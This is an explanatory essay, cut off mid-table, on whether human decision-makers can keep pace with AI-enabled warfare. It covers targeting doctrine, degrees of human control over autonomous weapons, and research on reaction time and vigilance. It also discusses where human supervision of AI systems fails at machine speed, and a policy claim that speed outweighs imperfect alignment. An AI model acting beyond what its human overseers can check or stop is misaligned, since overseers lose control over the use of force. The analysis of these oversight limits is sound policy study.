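# The speed of relevance: can human decision-makers keep pace with AI-enabled warfare?

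## Decision cycles, kill chains and degrees of human control

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search drone video, combine intelligence reports, rank possible targets and propose ways of striking them. Some weapons, once launched, can also select and attack a target without further instruction. The main argument for both uses is speed. Officers speak of acting at "the speed of relevance", which means acting on information before the situation has changed too much for the action to serve its purpose. Many officers and analysts conclude that human decision-makers are too slow for this, and that people should supervise machines instead of approving each step, or leave some engagements to machines entirely. Testing that conclusion requires knowing fairly precisely how a military decision is made, who does each part and how long each part takes.

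Much of the vocabulary comes from American doctrine, the official guidance on how US forces fight. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) is the last public edition of the US joint targeting manual. The Pentagon revised the manual again in April 2026 but did not release it, and public knowledge of the new text comes from Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

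### From detection to strike

In a hypothetical case, a surveillance drone crosses a wooded valley at 14:00 and its camera records a long vehicle under the trees. The vehicle is a mobile missile launcher whose crew plans to fire and drive away. Nobody had scheduled a strike on it, so US airmen would handle it through "dynamic targeting", their term for attacks outside the day's plan. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides such an attack into six steps, which together make up the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

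The find step began before the drone took off, when intelligence staff worked out where launchers were likely to hide. They sent the drone there, and now an analyst watching the video notices the vehicle, or image-recognition software flags it and the analyst looks again. Either way, at 14:02 the step has produced only a possible target.

To fix the target, staff must confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough to hit it. This is the job of the combat operations division in the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign. The staff point a second sensor at the valley, and software can merge the two sets of data and compare the vehicle's outline with known launchers. They also estimate the "window of vulnerability", the period in which a strike is still possible. It is now 14:08, and they expect the launcher to leave at about 14:35.

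Tracking continues through all the later steps. Sensor operators, or software that follows the vehicle from frame to frame, keep it in view. If they lose it, they have to fix it again and perhaps find it again.

Most of the deliberation happens in the fourth step, which is also named "target". Staff check the launcher against the law of war, the rules of engagement (the commander's limits on when force is allowed) and the list of places that no one may strike. They estimate the harm to nearby civilians, choose a weapon that suits the target, and see which aircraft are free. Then they draw up courses of action, which are proposed plans that match forces, weapons, routes and timing to a task. Here there might be three: divert two fighters already in the air, fire a missile from the ground once the airspace is clear, or hold fire and follow the launcher back to its depot. Software can do much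 of this work. Decision-support systems sort information or recommend actions and leave formal approval to a person. A prominent example is the Maven Smart System, which US forces use.

Someone then approves one of the options. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list this approval as one of several outputs of the "target" step, along with the damage estimate and the clearing of the area. Who gives it varies, since the joint force commander can delegate authority over urgent targets to the air commander, who can delegate it to the chief of the combat operations division. In this case the chief approves the fighters at 14:19.

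In the engage step, the staff send the order and confirm that the pilots have received and understood it. The pilots keep checking the target's identity until they release the missile, whose own software may then steer it. It hits at 14:28. In the last step, assess, analysts look at new images, possibly with software that compares them with the earlier ones, and recommend a second strike if the first missed.

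The kill chain can be much shorter when an armed drone itself finds the launcher. The U.S. Air Force expects the find and fix steps to happen almost together in that case, and the later steps may not need a long round of approvals.

### Latency, tempo and the OODA loop

Latency is the total time from first observation to effect. In the valley it was 28 minutes: two to find the launcher, six to fix its position, eleven for the "target" step, one to pass the order, and eight for the fighters' approach and the missile's flight. A given piece of software shortens only some of these steps. Better image recognition might save a few minutes at the start, but it would not shorten the final eight.

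Doing targeting steps at the same time can help as much as doing each step faster. In its doctrine, the U.S. Air Force notes that targeting may have to finish within minutes, and advises commanders to have staff do the steps simultaneously instead of in sequence. If the legal and damage checks had begun at 14:03, while the second sensor was still on its way, the missile would have landed five minutes sooner. The Air Force also warns that haste leaves staff less time to consider fuse settings and the direction of attack, and to coordinate with friendly forces, which raises the risk to those forces and to civilians.

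Tempo is the rate at which a force completes decisions and actions relative to its opponent. A headquarters that can pursue ten launchers at once, each with a latency of 28 minutes, has a higher tempo than one that pursues a single launcher in 20 minutes, even though its latency is longer. AI could improve either measure. Bloomberg News reported that the unpublished 2026 doctrine foresees both a shorter "sensor to shooter cycle" and a higher tempo of operations. The fastest pace is machine speed, at which software completes a cycle before a person could notice and respond.

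The usual explanation of why tempo matters is the OODA loop, developed by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* (Daniels, 2021) gives the version that most officers learn. Boyd had in mind a fighter pilot duelling a similar aircraft. The pilot observes what is happening, orients (makes sense of it, drawing on training, experience and culture), decides on a course of action and acts, then begins again because the action has changed the situation. Boyd held that a pilot who completed this loop faster than the opponent could dominate the fight.

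The launcher's crew are going through their own OODA loop. They hear the drone, guess what it means, and choose between firing early and driving off. If they are on the road before 14:28, the airmen's decision will be out of date, even if it was sound when they made it. The kill chain describes one side's work on one target, while the OODA loop describes a contest, so it appeals to people arguing for speed. Daniels doubts that it applies to a whole campaign as it does to a duel.

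### Levels of decision

Military writers sort decisions into three levels, and each has a customary time scale, though these are rules of thumb with many exceptions.

Tactical decisions concern a single engagement, such as whether a pilot releases a weapon or a ship's crew fires at an incoming missile. They usually take seconds, sometimes minutes. Operational decisions arrange many engagements into a campaign, and they take hours or days. Air planners assign aircraft to targets in a daily order, and for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "current operations" usually means the present 24 hours. Diverting two fighters to the valley is an operational decision as well as a tactical one, because it leaves another target unstruck. Strategic decisions settle whether to fight, for what ends and within what limits. Political leaders and the most senior commanders make most of them, over days, months or longer.

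A single strike can involve more than one level of decision-making. Some targets are so sensitive that only an authority above the joint force commander can approve a strike on them. If the launcher in the valley might carry a nuclear warhead, that authority has to make a decision with strategic consequences within the same 35 minutes.

### Decisions as the output of a process

The chief of the combat operations division approved the strike on the launcher at 14:19. This was a decision point, the moment at which a person or program chooses one option and closes off the others. But other people had already decided to watch the valley and identified the vehicle, and others, possibly with software, had drawn up the three options the chief chose from. The chief also did not produce the estimate that the launcher would leave at 14:35, which made delay look risky.

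A 2022 essay on E-International Relations, a website for scholars of world politics, argues that decisions are outputs of a process rather than isolated events, so when AI changes the inputs, it changes the result even if the same person gives final approval. Commanders may therefore give up much of their control while keeping every formal approval. Known faults of AI systems, such as bias and opacity, would also enter the decision through these inputs.

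The US Army's planning methods support this description. The Army uses "decision point" in a narrower sense than the one above, for a place and time at which planners expect the commander to make a key choice. Staff prepare for these choices with a decision support matrix, a table that pairs possible events with responses. For example, it might pair enemy tanks crossing a certain bridge with a counterattack by the reserve brigade. When the tanks do cross, much of the decision was made days earlier, and the remaining task is to recognise that the moment has come. This is hard because reports arrive quickly from many sources and the enemy is trying to deceive.

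This view of decisions supports arguments on both sides of the dispute about speed. Those who worry about AI can answer any assurance that "a human approves every strike" by asking what was left for the human to decide. Those who want faster action can reply that commanders can exercise human judgement beforehand, through the priorities and limits they set, rather than in the last seconds. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already recommend coordinating and deciding as much as possible in advance when a target is fleeting. How far this can replace judgement at the time of the strike depends on how well commanders foresaw the situation in which the weapon is used.

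### In, on and out of the loop

The common shorthand for human control describes a person's place in relation to the machine's cycle. A person *in* the loop must approve each action. A person *on* the loop can interrupt the machine, which otherwise carries on. A person *out* of the loop can neither approve actions nor interrupt the machine once it is running.

The Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives examples of three degrees of human control. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it dives into a target. Operators of its earlier versions chose the target and flew the weapon until its final dive, which was automated, so they were in the loop. The company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, meaning that the drone can carry out the whole mission while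 the operator watches and can step in. Israel's Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, detects and attacks radar transmitters by itself, which arguably puts people out of the loop.

The Altius also shows that a drone's hardware does little to determine its degree of human control. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target, which would put that operator in the loop. A change of orders could move the same drone into another category.

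Official US terms differ a little from the shorthand. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) governs such weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates "in the loop" with the directive's semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. These include "fire and forget" missiles, although the operator may be unable to intervene after launch, and weapons sent against "a particular formation of enemy tanks". Just Security describes a difficult case in which a swarm of drones sets out against such a formation 20 minutes after a scout has spotted it, and arrives to find that the tanks have scattered. The directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one.

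"On the loop" corresponds to "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons, which an operator must be able to stop "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This supervision helps only if the operator has time to intervene. Even so, the U.S. Department of Defense exempts operator-supervised weapons from its special senior review if they defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target objects, not people.

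US policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, although many people believe it does. The political scientist Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls that supposed requirement a myth. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that someone can meet the actual requirement by assessing the surroundings and choosing to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News in June 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but this describes practice, which may change. The April 2026 doctrine describes a future move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and a White House memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update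 the policy directive itself.

The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons. Planning software that proposed the three options in the valley could therefore fall outside it, however much that software shaped the strike, and the pilots' missile would still count as semi-autonomous. The safeguard for such software is the person who reads its recommendation. That person may rely on the output more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or reject it even though it is more reliable than the alternative (algorithm aversion).

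## What "speed of relevance" means

The phrase came into wide military use through two Americans who meant different things by it. James Mattis, then secretary of defense, used it mostly to complain about how slowly the Pentagon changes and buys equipment. General Joseph Dunford, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used it to talk about decisions in a crisis or war. The claim that people are too slow for modern combat is also about decisions, but the best-known official text uses the phrase in Mattis's sense.

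### The phrase in official texts

That text is the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy*, the public version of a plan that Mattis signed in January 2018. The words "Deliver performance at the speed of relevance" head a paragraph about buying and fielding technology, in the chapter on management reform. Mattis argued that success goes to the country that integrates a new technology best, even if another country developed it first. He promised faster delivery and "frequent modular upgrades", which replace parts of a system without waiting to replace the whole. Later in the chapter he objected to electronics and software that stay the same for more than a decade, so the delays that worried him lasted years.

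A few words in the paragraph support the opposite reading, since Mattis also wanted "timely decisions" for the forces, but he did not discuss commanders under fire. Artificial intelligence appears in another chapter, in a list of planned investments.

Mattis's speech presenting the strategy that month, *Remarks by Secretary Mattis on the National Defense Strategy*, has the same emphasis. He used the phrase twice, first for "significant change" in general and then for a "culture of performance and affordability". Immediately after the second use, he said that the bureaucracy responded too slowly to the need for new equipment.

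The phrase is at least four months older than the strategy. *Mattis* (2017), a Department of Defense news report, quotes Mattis telling an Air Force Association conference on 20 September 2017 that forces which failed to adapt "at the speed of relevance" would lose advantages they had held since the Second World War. Procurement was also a concern at the conference, where General John Hyten, who ran US Strategic Command, feared the country had "lost the ability to go fast", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. By December the navy secretary, Richard Spencer, was using a variant, which appears in the headline of Military Times' *US Navy secretary describes 'speed of relevancy' needed in the military* (2017).

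Dunford came to the phrase from a different worry, that leaders had far less time to choose. In a January 2017 article from NDU Press (2017), the publishing arm of the US National Defense University, he wrote that "decision space has collapsed". His example was North Korea. American planners had once expected a war there to stay on the peninsula, but North Korean missiles and cyberattacks could now quickly threaten the United States. He called this problem "the speed of war". The following year, in *The Character of War and Strategic Landscape Have Changed*, Dunford (2018) wrote that the armed forces must be ready "to make decisions at the speed of relevance". He reasoned that a country could recover from a bad start in earlier wars, but could no longer assume it would be able to.

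Dunford was thinking mainly of the defense secretary's decisions about which region should have priority and which forces should go there, as he explained in an interview with Garamone (2018), *Global Integration Seeks to Buy Leaders Decision Time, Increase 'Speed of Relevance'*. If war broke out in Korea, for instance, commanders everywhere else would have to give up or move forces at once, so he wanted their supporting plans ready beforehand. He also wanted the secretary to rehearse such choices in exercises.

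The Joint Staff had begun to use AI and data analysis to track where major units were and how ready they were, and work that used to take weeks now took seconds. Dunford said he wanted to give leaders more time to study their options. In this early use of the phrase in connection with AI, machines sped up staff work so that people could think for longer, which is nearly the opposite of the argument that people should step back.

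After that the phrase spread quickly and lost precision. Joe Dransfield, a Royal Navy officer teaching at the US Naval War College, noticed his students using it in several senses and surveyed its uses in *How Relevant is the Speed of Relevance?*, published in The Strategy Bridge. US Air Force leaders connected it with building their next fighter in under five years, while the Army associated it with "better relationships, better ideas". The arms maker Raytheon put it in the title of a video series, and the Lexington Institute, a think tank, linked it to cloud computing. Dransfield admitted that he had chosen his examples selectively, and he thought the two original senses could fit together, with Dunford's as part of Mattis's. But it bothered him that everyone who used the phrase believed they agreed.

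The confusion matters for the dispute about human control because evidence that the Pentagon takes ten years to replace a radio does not show that an officer takes too long to approve a strike. A government could agree that procurement is too slow and reform its contracts without changing the officer's role in approving strikes.

### Latency and the relevance window

Dunford's sense can be stated exactly. Each piece of information has a relevance window, which is how long it stays valid enough to act on. A decision is timely if its latency is shorter than that window.

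The window for striking the missile launcher in the wooded valley was 35 minutes, and the strike landed after 28, so it was timely. But the window also depends on the strike's purpose. If the commander mainly wanted to stop the launcher from firing, and the crew were going to fire after 25 minutes, the same strike came three minutes late.

Staff seldom know in advance when a target will leave, so it helps to think in probabilities. Suppose that launchers of this kind stay put for 20 minutes on average, and that a launcher is equally likely to leave in any given minute however long it has already waited. The chance that it is still there after a delay of *L* minutes is then

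exp(−*L*/20)

where exp is the exponential function. After 60 minutes the chance is about 5%, after 20 minutes 37%, after 5 minutes 78% and after 1 minute 95%. (It is below half at 20 minutes because a few launchers stay very long and pull up the average. Half of them have gone after about 14 minutes.)

The same formula works for other targets with the 20 replaced by their own average stay. These are illustrative figures, not measurements:

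| Latency | Target stays 2 minutes on average | 20 minutes | 20 hours | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | under 1% | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| 20 minutes | under 1% | 37% | 98% | 100% |
| 5 minutes | 8% | 78% | over 99% | 100% |
| 1 minute | 61% | 95% | over 99% | 100% |

Only the ratio of latency to the target's average stay matters. An hour's delay against a target that stays for 20 hours is no worse than a minute's delay against one that stays for 20 minutes.

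Each successive halving of latency also brings a smaller gain. At the valley's latency of 28 minutes, a launcher of the 20-minute kind has a 25% chance of still being there. Halving the latency to 14 minutes raises that to 50%, and further halvings give 70%, 84% and 92%. The first halving therefore adds 25 percentage points and the fourth adds 8. Going from one minute to one second adds less than 5. Each minute saved is worth a little more when latency is short, but by then there are few minutes left to save, and a person may be using them to check the target. Even a gain of less than 5 points could justify a lot if the launcher carries a nuclear warhead.

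The model does not account for the drills that real crews follow. If every crew drove off exactly 20 minutes after parking, a strike after 19 minutes would work as well as a strike after one, and a strike after 21 would be useless. The formula also gives only the chance that the vehicle is still there, not the chance that it is a launcher, so it is not enough to determine how much review time is worth taking.

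The bridge is a useful contrast because it does not move. If the purpose is to cut a supply route that the enemy will need for months, commanders can take another day to decide and lose very little. If the purpose is to stop a column of tanks, they have only until the tanks are across. In either case, a train full of passengers may arrive within a minute of the last look. A single decision can therefore rest on several facts that stay true for different lengths of time, and the absence of civilians may be the one that changes soonest. A faster process helps to keep that information current. So does looking again just before the weapon is released, which does not require anyone to decide faster.

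### Raw speed, tempo, decision advantage and machine speed

Speed of relevance means something different from these terms, though people often use them interchangeably. Raw speed is only low latency, which can be useless, as the bridge example shows.

A higher tempo can make each decision less timely. On the figures above, a headquarters that pursues a single launcher with a latency of 20 minutes has a 37% chance of finding it still in place. One that pursues ten launchers at once, with a latency of 28 minutes, will find two or three of them still in place. It destroys more launchers, even though each of its decisions is more likely to come too late.

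Decision advantage, or decision superiority, means deciding better and faster than the opponent. Dransfield included both quality and speed in the concept, but admitted that a force would find it hard to measure whether it had achieved either. The advantage is relative, so one side can have it even when both act on outdated information.

Speed can also reduce the quality of decisions. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Untying the Ooda Loop* argues this against the current rush. Boyd's loop corrects itself because people observe the results of their actions and think again. When software merges the steps, the process runs straight from prediction to action, driven by the algorithm's confidence score. An algorithm can give a wrong prediction a high confidence score, and without the loop nobody is in a position to notice the error.

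The term "machine speed" describes whether a person or a machine completes the cycle. According to The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion article, a cycle runs at human speed as long as a person handles the "decide" step, however quickly software does the rest. The article calls this "augmented human speed". Whether that is fast enough depends on the window, which varies by engagement. A person with good software who got the whole process down to two minutes would find the launcher still in place about 90% of the time, but could do nothing against something that is over in three seconds. The article limits its case to a specific class of decisions, beginning with cyber defence, and leaves most planning and intelligence work to people.

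### Change during the decision itself

Murray, Annett and Giordano (2026) write about cognitive warfare, the contest over what people believe and how they decide. In *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1*, an essay that the US National Defense University published in August, they say they think the account given so far, in which staff observe a situation once and it later expires, is too static. Boyd's loop allows for adjustment between cycles, but they argue that AI now changes the information people see so quickly that the situation shifts within a single cycle, and that staff who did everything right will still be acting on an old picture. Their sequel, *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 2* (2026), calls this mismatch a "temporal gap".

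In a hypothetical case, a headquarters learns at 09:00 of a rumour that its soldiers have poisoned a town's well. Staff draft a denial, a lawyer reads it, a general approves it, and they broadcast it at 15:00. By then the townspeople have forgotten the rumour and are angry about a shooting at a checkpoint. The denial revives the rumour and makes the headquarters seem to be avoiding the subject of the shooting, even though each step was reasonable given what the staff knew at 09:00.

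Murray and colleagues argue that a decision based on one early look may no longer fit the situation, but a slower process that tries to follow events may finish too late to act. They attribute this partly to organisations observing rarely, and mostly early in the cycle. This is the more useful half of their diagnosis because it separates the age of the information from the time taken to decide. In the invented case, one more look at 14:50 would have stopped the broadcast. They propose that machines observe continuously while a person still makes the decision.

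The two essays are conceptual. Murray and colleagues do not measure how fast beliefs change or how often decisions fail for this reason. Change during a decision is also not a new problem, since it already arises with mobile launchers. Beliefs differ from launchers because messages from both sides keep changing them, so the relevance window may get shorter if both sides automate their messages. Under the formula, if a force halves its latency from 28 minutes to 14, and the average life of its information also halves, from 20 minutes to 10, its chance of being in time stays at 25%.

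### The "AI-first" strategy of January 2026

Current American policy still calls for speed but has dropped the word "relevance". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, whose title was by then secretary of war, signed a memorandum telling the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum never uses Mattis's phrase, but in a section headed "Speed Wins" Hegseth calls military AI a race and tells officials to treat cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables".

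It contains both of the older senses. Like Mattis, Hegseth wants new technology sooner. He ordered officials to get the latest commercial AI models to the forces within 30 days of public release, and he set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not fixed by law. He told officials to look for obstacles in areas including testing and certification. He also wants faster operations. One of seven lead projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Another, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Every project must report how quickly it deploys software and how long its operational cycles take.

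In the memorandum's most contested sentence, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not estimate either risk or define alignment, which in AI research usually means how far a system does what its makers and users intend. The memorandum does not mention human approval of the use of force. Hegseth did not repeal the weapons directive, which requires appropriate human judgement, but he told officials to bring existing AI guidance into line with his new priorities. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano interpret the wider adoption drive, which includes plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on military networks, as a change in who holds decision-making authority.

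Hegseth also did not ask how long information stays valid. If cycle time is the only measure, a minute saved in targeting a bridge counts as much as a minute saved in targeting a launcher, even though the launcher may move.

The US Navy Department's own AI strategy, approved later in 2026, has the same weakness in a more precise form. Its main yardstick is "Mean Time to Effect", which The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* describes as the time from capturing new data to a concrete military response or adaptation. That is nearly latency, but "adaptation" could cover a software update as well as a missile strike. The mean also doesn't show how much response times vary. A ship that always takes 20 minutes to strike would catch 37% of the launchers in the example. A ship that takes one minute half the time and 39 minutes the other half has the same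 mean, but would catch about 55%. To tell the two apart, the Navy would need to record how long each target stayed in place as well as how long each response took.

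## How fast people decide, and which engagements are faster

People can press a button about a fifth of a second after a light appears. Experienced fire commanders usually need less than a minute to choose how to fight a familiar kind of fire, and military staff may spend months planning a campaign. Whether people are too slow for combat therefore depends on the decision and the time available for it.

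### Reactions and simple choices

The lower limit is simple reaction time, the delay between an expected signal and a fixed response to it. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) measured it in 1,469 New Zealand adults, who clicked a mouse whenever a bull's eye appeared on a screen. The mean was 231 milliseconds (ms), or 213 ms after correction for delays in the monitor and mouse. Age made little difference, about half a millisecond per year.

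People respond more slowly when they have to tell signals apart. *Age-related slowing of response selection and production* describes an experiment in which participants had to distinguish a target from shapes that might share its colour or form. The youngest group took 476 ms on average and the oldest 595 ms. Even this task did not require them to work out whether the signal was genuine or what would happen after they pressed the button.

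Hick's law describes how reaction time grows with the number of possible signals. The psychologist William Hick arranged ten lamps in a rough circle, gave each participant a key for every finger, and timed how long they took to press the key that matched the lit lamp. Liu, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *How Relevant is Hick’s Law for HCI?*, review this research. For equally likely signals, the law is

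*T* = *a* + *b* log₂ *n*

where *T* is the reaction time, *n* is the number of possible signals, and *a* and *b* are constants that researchers measure for each task. Every doubling of *n* adds the same amount of time, *b*, which was about 200 ms in Hick's task. Suppose a watch officer has one button for each of two kinds of threat, and the navy then adds six more kinds. The logarithm rises from 1 to 3, so the officer needs 2 × 200 = 400 ms longer.

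Hick's law holds for roughly two to sixteen options, and practice weakens it. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which two months of practice reduced the time added by each doubling of the options from 73 ms to 23 ms. They also doubt that the law extends to tasks that involve much deciding. In Hick's task, each signal has an assigned response, but the officer choosing among three ways to strike the launcher in the valley had none. The officer spent most of the time working out what each plan would do, and Hick's law doesn't predict how long that takes.

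### Speed against accuracy

People are usually less accurate when they answer faster. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces this finding for choices back to 1911, when the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied with the time they took. The leading explanation is that people gather evidence piece by piece until they have enough to decide. Someone who settles for less evidence answers sooner but is more likely to be misled by chance features of that evidence.

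Heitz describes one of his own experiments, in which people had to name the middle letter in a row such as HHSHH before deadlines of 200 to 700 ms. Their fastest answers were little better than guesses. With more time, their accuracy rose steeply, then more slowly, and then levelled off. People with low working memory capacity improved more slowly but seemed to reach the same level. A test with a single short deadline would have understated these people's ability.

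The pace of work also affects how fast people decide. If the next case arrives as soon as they finish the last, they get the most right answers per minute by deciding quickly, even though they make more mistakes. If there is a long gap between cases, they do better by taking more care. Heitz reports that many people adjust this way, though some don't. But this calculation includes only the time lost to a mistake, so it is a poor guide for a targeting cell, where a mistake may kill a family.

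### Recognition by experienced commanders

The psychologist Gary Klein, funded by the US Army, studied decisions closer to those of a military commander. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years of experience, about 32 difficult incidents. They identified 156 decision points. The officers made about 78% of these decisions in less than a minute, and often in less than 30 seconds.

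The officers managed this mostly without comparing options. At over 80% of the decision points, they recognised a familiar type of situation, and a typical response came to mind with it. Klein and colleagues called this process recognition-primed decision. They found signs that officers had compared two or more options in fewer than 12% of cases. Klein adds in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting* (1995) that officers often test a response by imagining how it would play out. If they foresee a problem, they modify the plan or drop it. They take the first plan they expect to work, without looking for the best one.

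Recognition also helps people notice when something is wrong. One officer led his crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the seat of the fire, at the back. The water had too little effect, and the house was very hot and oddly quiet. He didn't know why, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The main fire had been in the basement. He credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues think he had noticed that the heat, the sound and the fire's response to water did not fit together as they normally do.

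Such quick decisions depend on situation awareness, a person's understanding of what is happening and how it is likely to develop. At a chemical plant fire, for example, an officer had his crew cool the storage tanks with water before applying foam, and judged from the steam and heat waves when the tanks were cool enough. When he later learned that runoff had seeped into the basement next door, he called for more crews at once. He could do so because he had been following the fire throughout. Someone asked to approve a target that software has just picked out may have no such background, and will need time to understand the situation as well as to choose.

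The study by Klein and colleagues is good evidence that experts can decide quickly, but weaker evidence that they decide well, because the researchers did not set out to judge whether the decisions were correct. The experts also reported their decision times from memory, and the researchers counted answers such as "immediately" as less than a minute.

Speed also depended on familiarity. One fire, at an oil pumping station, burned for almost a week and was unlike anything the local firefighters had seen. They took more than five minutes over 9 of their 22 decisions, and some discussions went on for hours. None of the 134 decisions in the other incidents took more than five minutes. Klein later looked at 25 poor decisions and found that lack of experience was by far the most common cause. An officer facing a new weapon or an enemy practising deception may be in a situation more like the pumping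 station fire than an ordinary house fire.

### Long watches

A person on the loop may have to watch for hours to catch an error that rarely occurs. According to *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, Norman Mackworth observed during the Second World War that radar operators detected less the longer they watched. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) count it among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology.

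The decline in vigilance typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, and half of it comes in the first 15 minutes. Its size varies with the task. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites an experiment in which detection fell by 15% during half an hour of monotonous work.

In Mackworth's experiments, a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, but urging people to pay attention did nothing. *The vigilance decrement* (Raymond Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports this in a review of 75 years of research and describes a long dispute about the cause. Watchers may become worse at telling signals from background, become more reluctant to report doubtful signals, or stop looking. A commander could encourage crews to report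 doubtful signals, but that would not help if they had stopped looking.

The reaction times above are therefore faster than a supervisor's would be on a quiet night. Woods and colleagues tested people for about four minutes, and the next bull's eye always came within two seconds.

### The time that engagements allow

On 30 January 2024 a cruise missile fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, shot it down. Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, describes Phalanx as automated. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) describes it as a last-ditch defence that can fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute.

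*US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (Tollast, 2024) puts the speed of such missiles at around 1,100 km/h. At that speed, a missile covers the last mile in about five seconds. A sailor could press a stop button in that time, but could hardly check whether the radar was tracking a missile or a friendly aircraft. People make most of the decisions about a gun like this when they switch it to automatic and choose what it may fire at.

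Ships also have longer-range defences. US destroyers had intercepted earlier Houthi missiles at eight miles or more, according to CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*. At the same speed, a missile eight miles away leaves about 42 seconds, enough for an officer to approve a launch if the crew has already identified the threat. But crews often have only seconds to decide whether to engage a drone or ballistic missile and which weapon to use, according to CBS News's *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission to stop Houthi Red Sea attacks*. The choice of weapon matters because some of the Navy's interceptors cost as much as $4 million, while some of the drones cost about $10,000.

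The strategist Lawrence Freedman, in a foreword to *Human, Machine, War* (Wright, Miklaucic and Veazie, 2025), writes that missile defence is so urgent that only a machine can calculate the missile's path, what it might hit and which interceptors are available. But a person may still be able to decide whether to fire. If 42 seconds are available and software finishes the calculations in one, an officer has most of the remaining 41 to consider the result.

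The time defenders have to decide whether to engage a drone depends heavily on when they notice it. A drone flying at 180 km/h covers 3 km a minute, so they have ten minutes if radar detects it 30 km away, but six seconds if a soldier first sees it above a tree line 300 metres away. Better sensors can therefore make human approval possible where it was not before. But if 40 such drones appear on radar together at 30 km, one officer reviewing them in turn has an average of 15 seconds for each.

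Close air combat is faster still. In trials at Edwards Air Force Base in California, AI software flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter, against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*). At that speed, an aircraft covers that distance in about 1.1 seconds. Two pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the software. They never had to take over during the 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 (Defense News, 2024, *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet*). Combat demonstrations continued in 2024, according to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency.

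A human pilot flew the other aircraft in the trials, so they do not establish that people are too slow for a dogfight. Pilots cope with one-second passes by anticipating them. Someone supervising an AI pilot must also anticipate its mistakes, and can do little about one that begins during the pass. The test pilots were also supervising the flying, which is a different job from checking whether the other aircraft is an enemy. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told Kohler that they had to solve the problem of dogfighting to start testing autonomous AI in the air.

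In cyber defence, the time available to respond has shrunk quickly. The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the mean time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack that exploits it. That interval fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects that it will fall below an hour later in 2026 and below a minute by 2028.

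If the projections hold, defenders will have to decide in advance which repairs software may install by itself. But the figures don't show how long any one network has before it is attacked, because the first observed attack may be on a different network. They also don't measure how long a person takes to review a repair.

Most other military decisions allow far more time. The launcher in the valley was expected to stay for 35 minutes. Deliberate targeting (strikes planned in advance) often follows a daily order, and campaign planning takes days to months. Even if planning software drafts the options in seconds, commanders still have hours to reject them and ask for others. A warning of nuclear attack is an exception, since it may leave political leaders only minutes. Freedman adds that many military problems involve priorities for scarce resources and depend on unreliable networks, so they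 are not narrow calculations.

Staff can run short of time even in deliberate targeting if they have too many targets. An officer who must approve 400 in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each, even if every target is immobile, such as a bridge. The quota causes this time pressure, and the headquarters could ease it by assigning more officers or approving fewer targets.

The times below come from reported figures, calculations from reported speeds, and the examples above. The last column is a judgement about what a person can usefully do in that time, not a description of current rules.

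| Engagement | Time available | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on pass in close air combat | About 1 second | Interrupt an AI pilot, at best; otherwise set rules beforehand |
| Phalanx against a cruise missile one mile away | About 5 seconds | Interrupt, at best; otherwise set rules beforehand |
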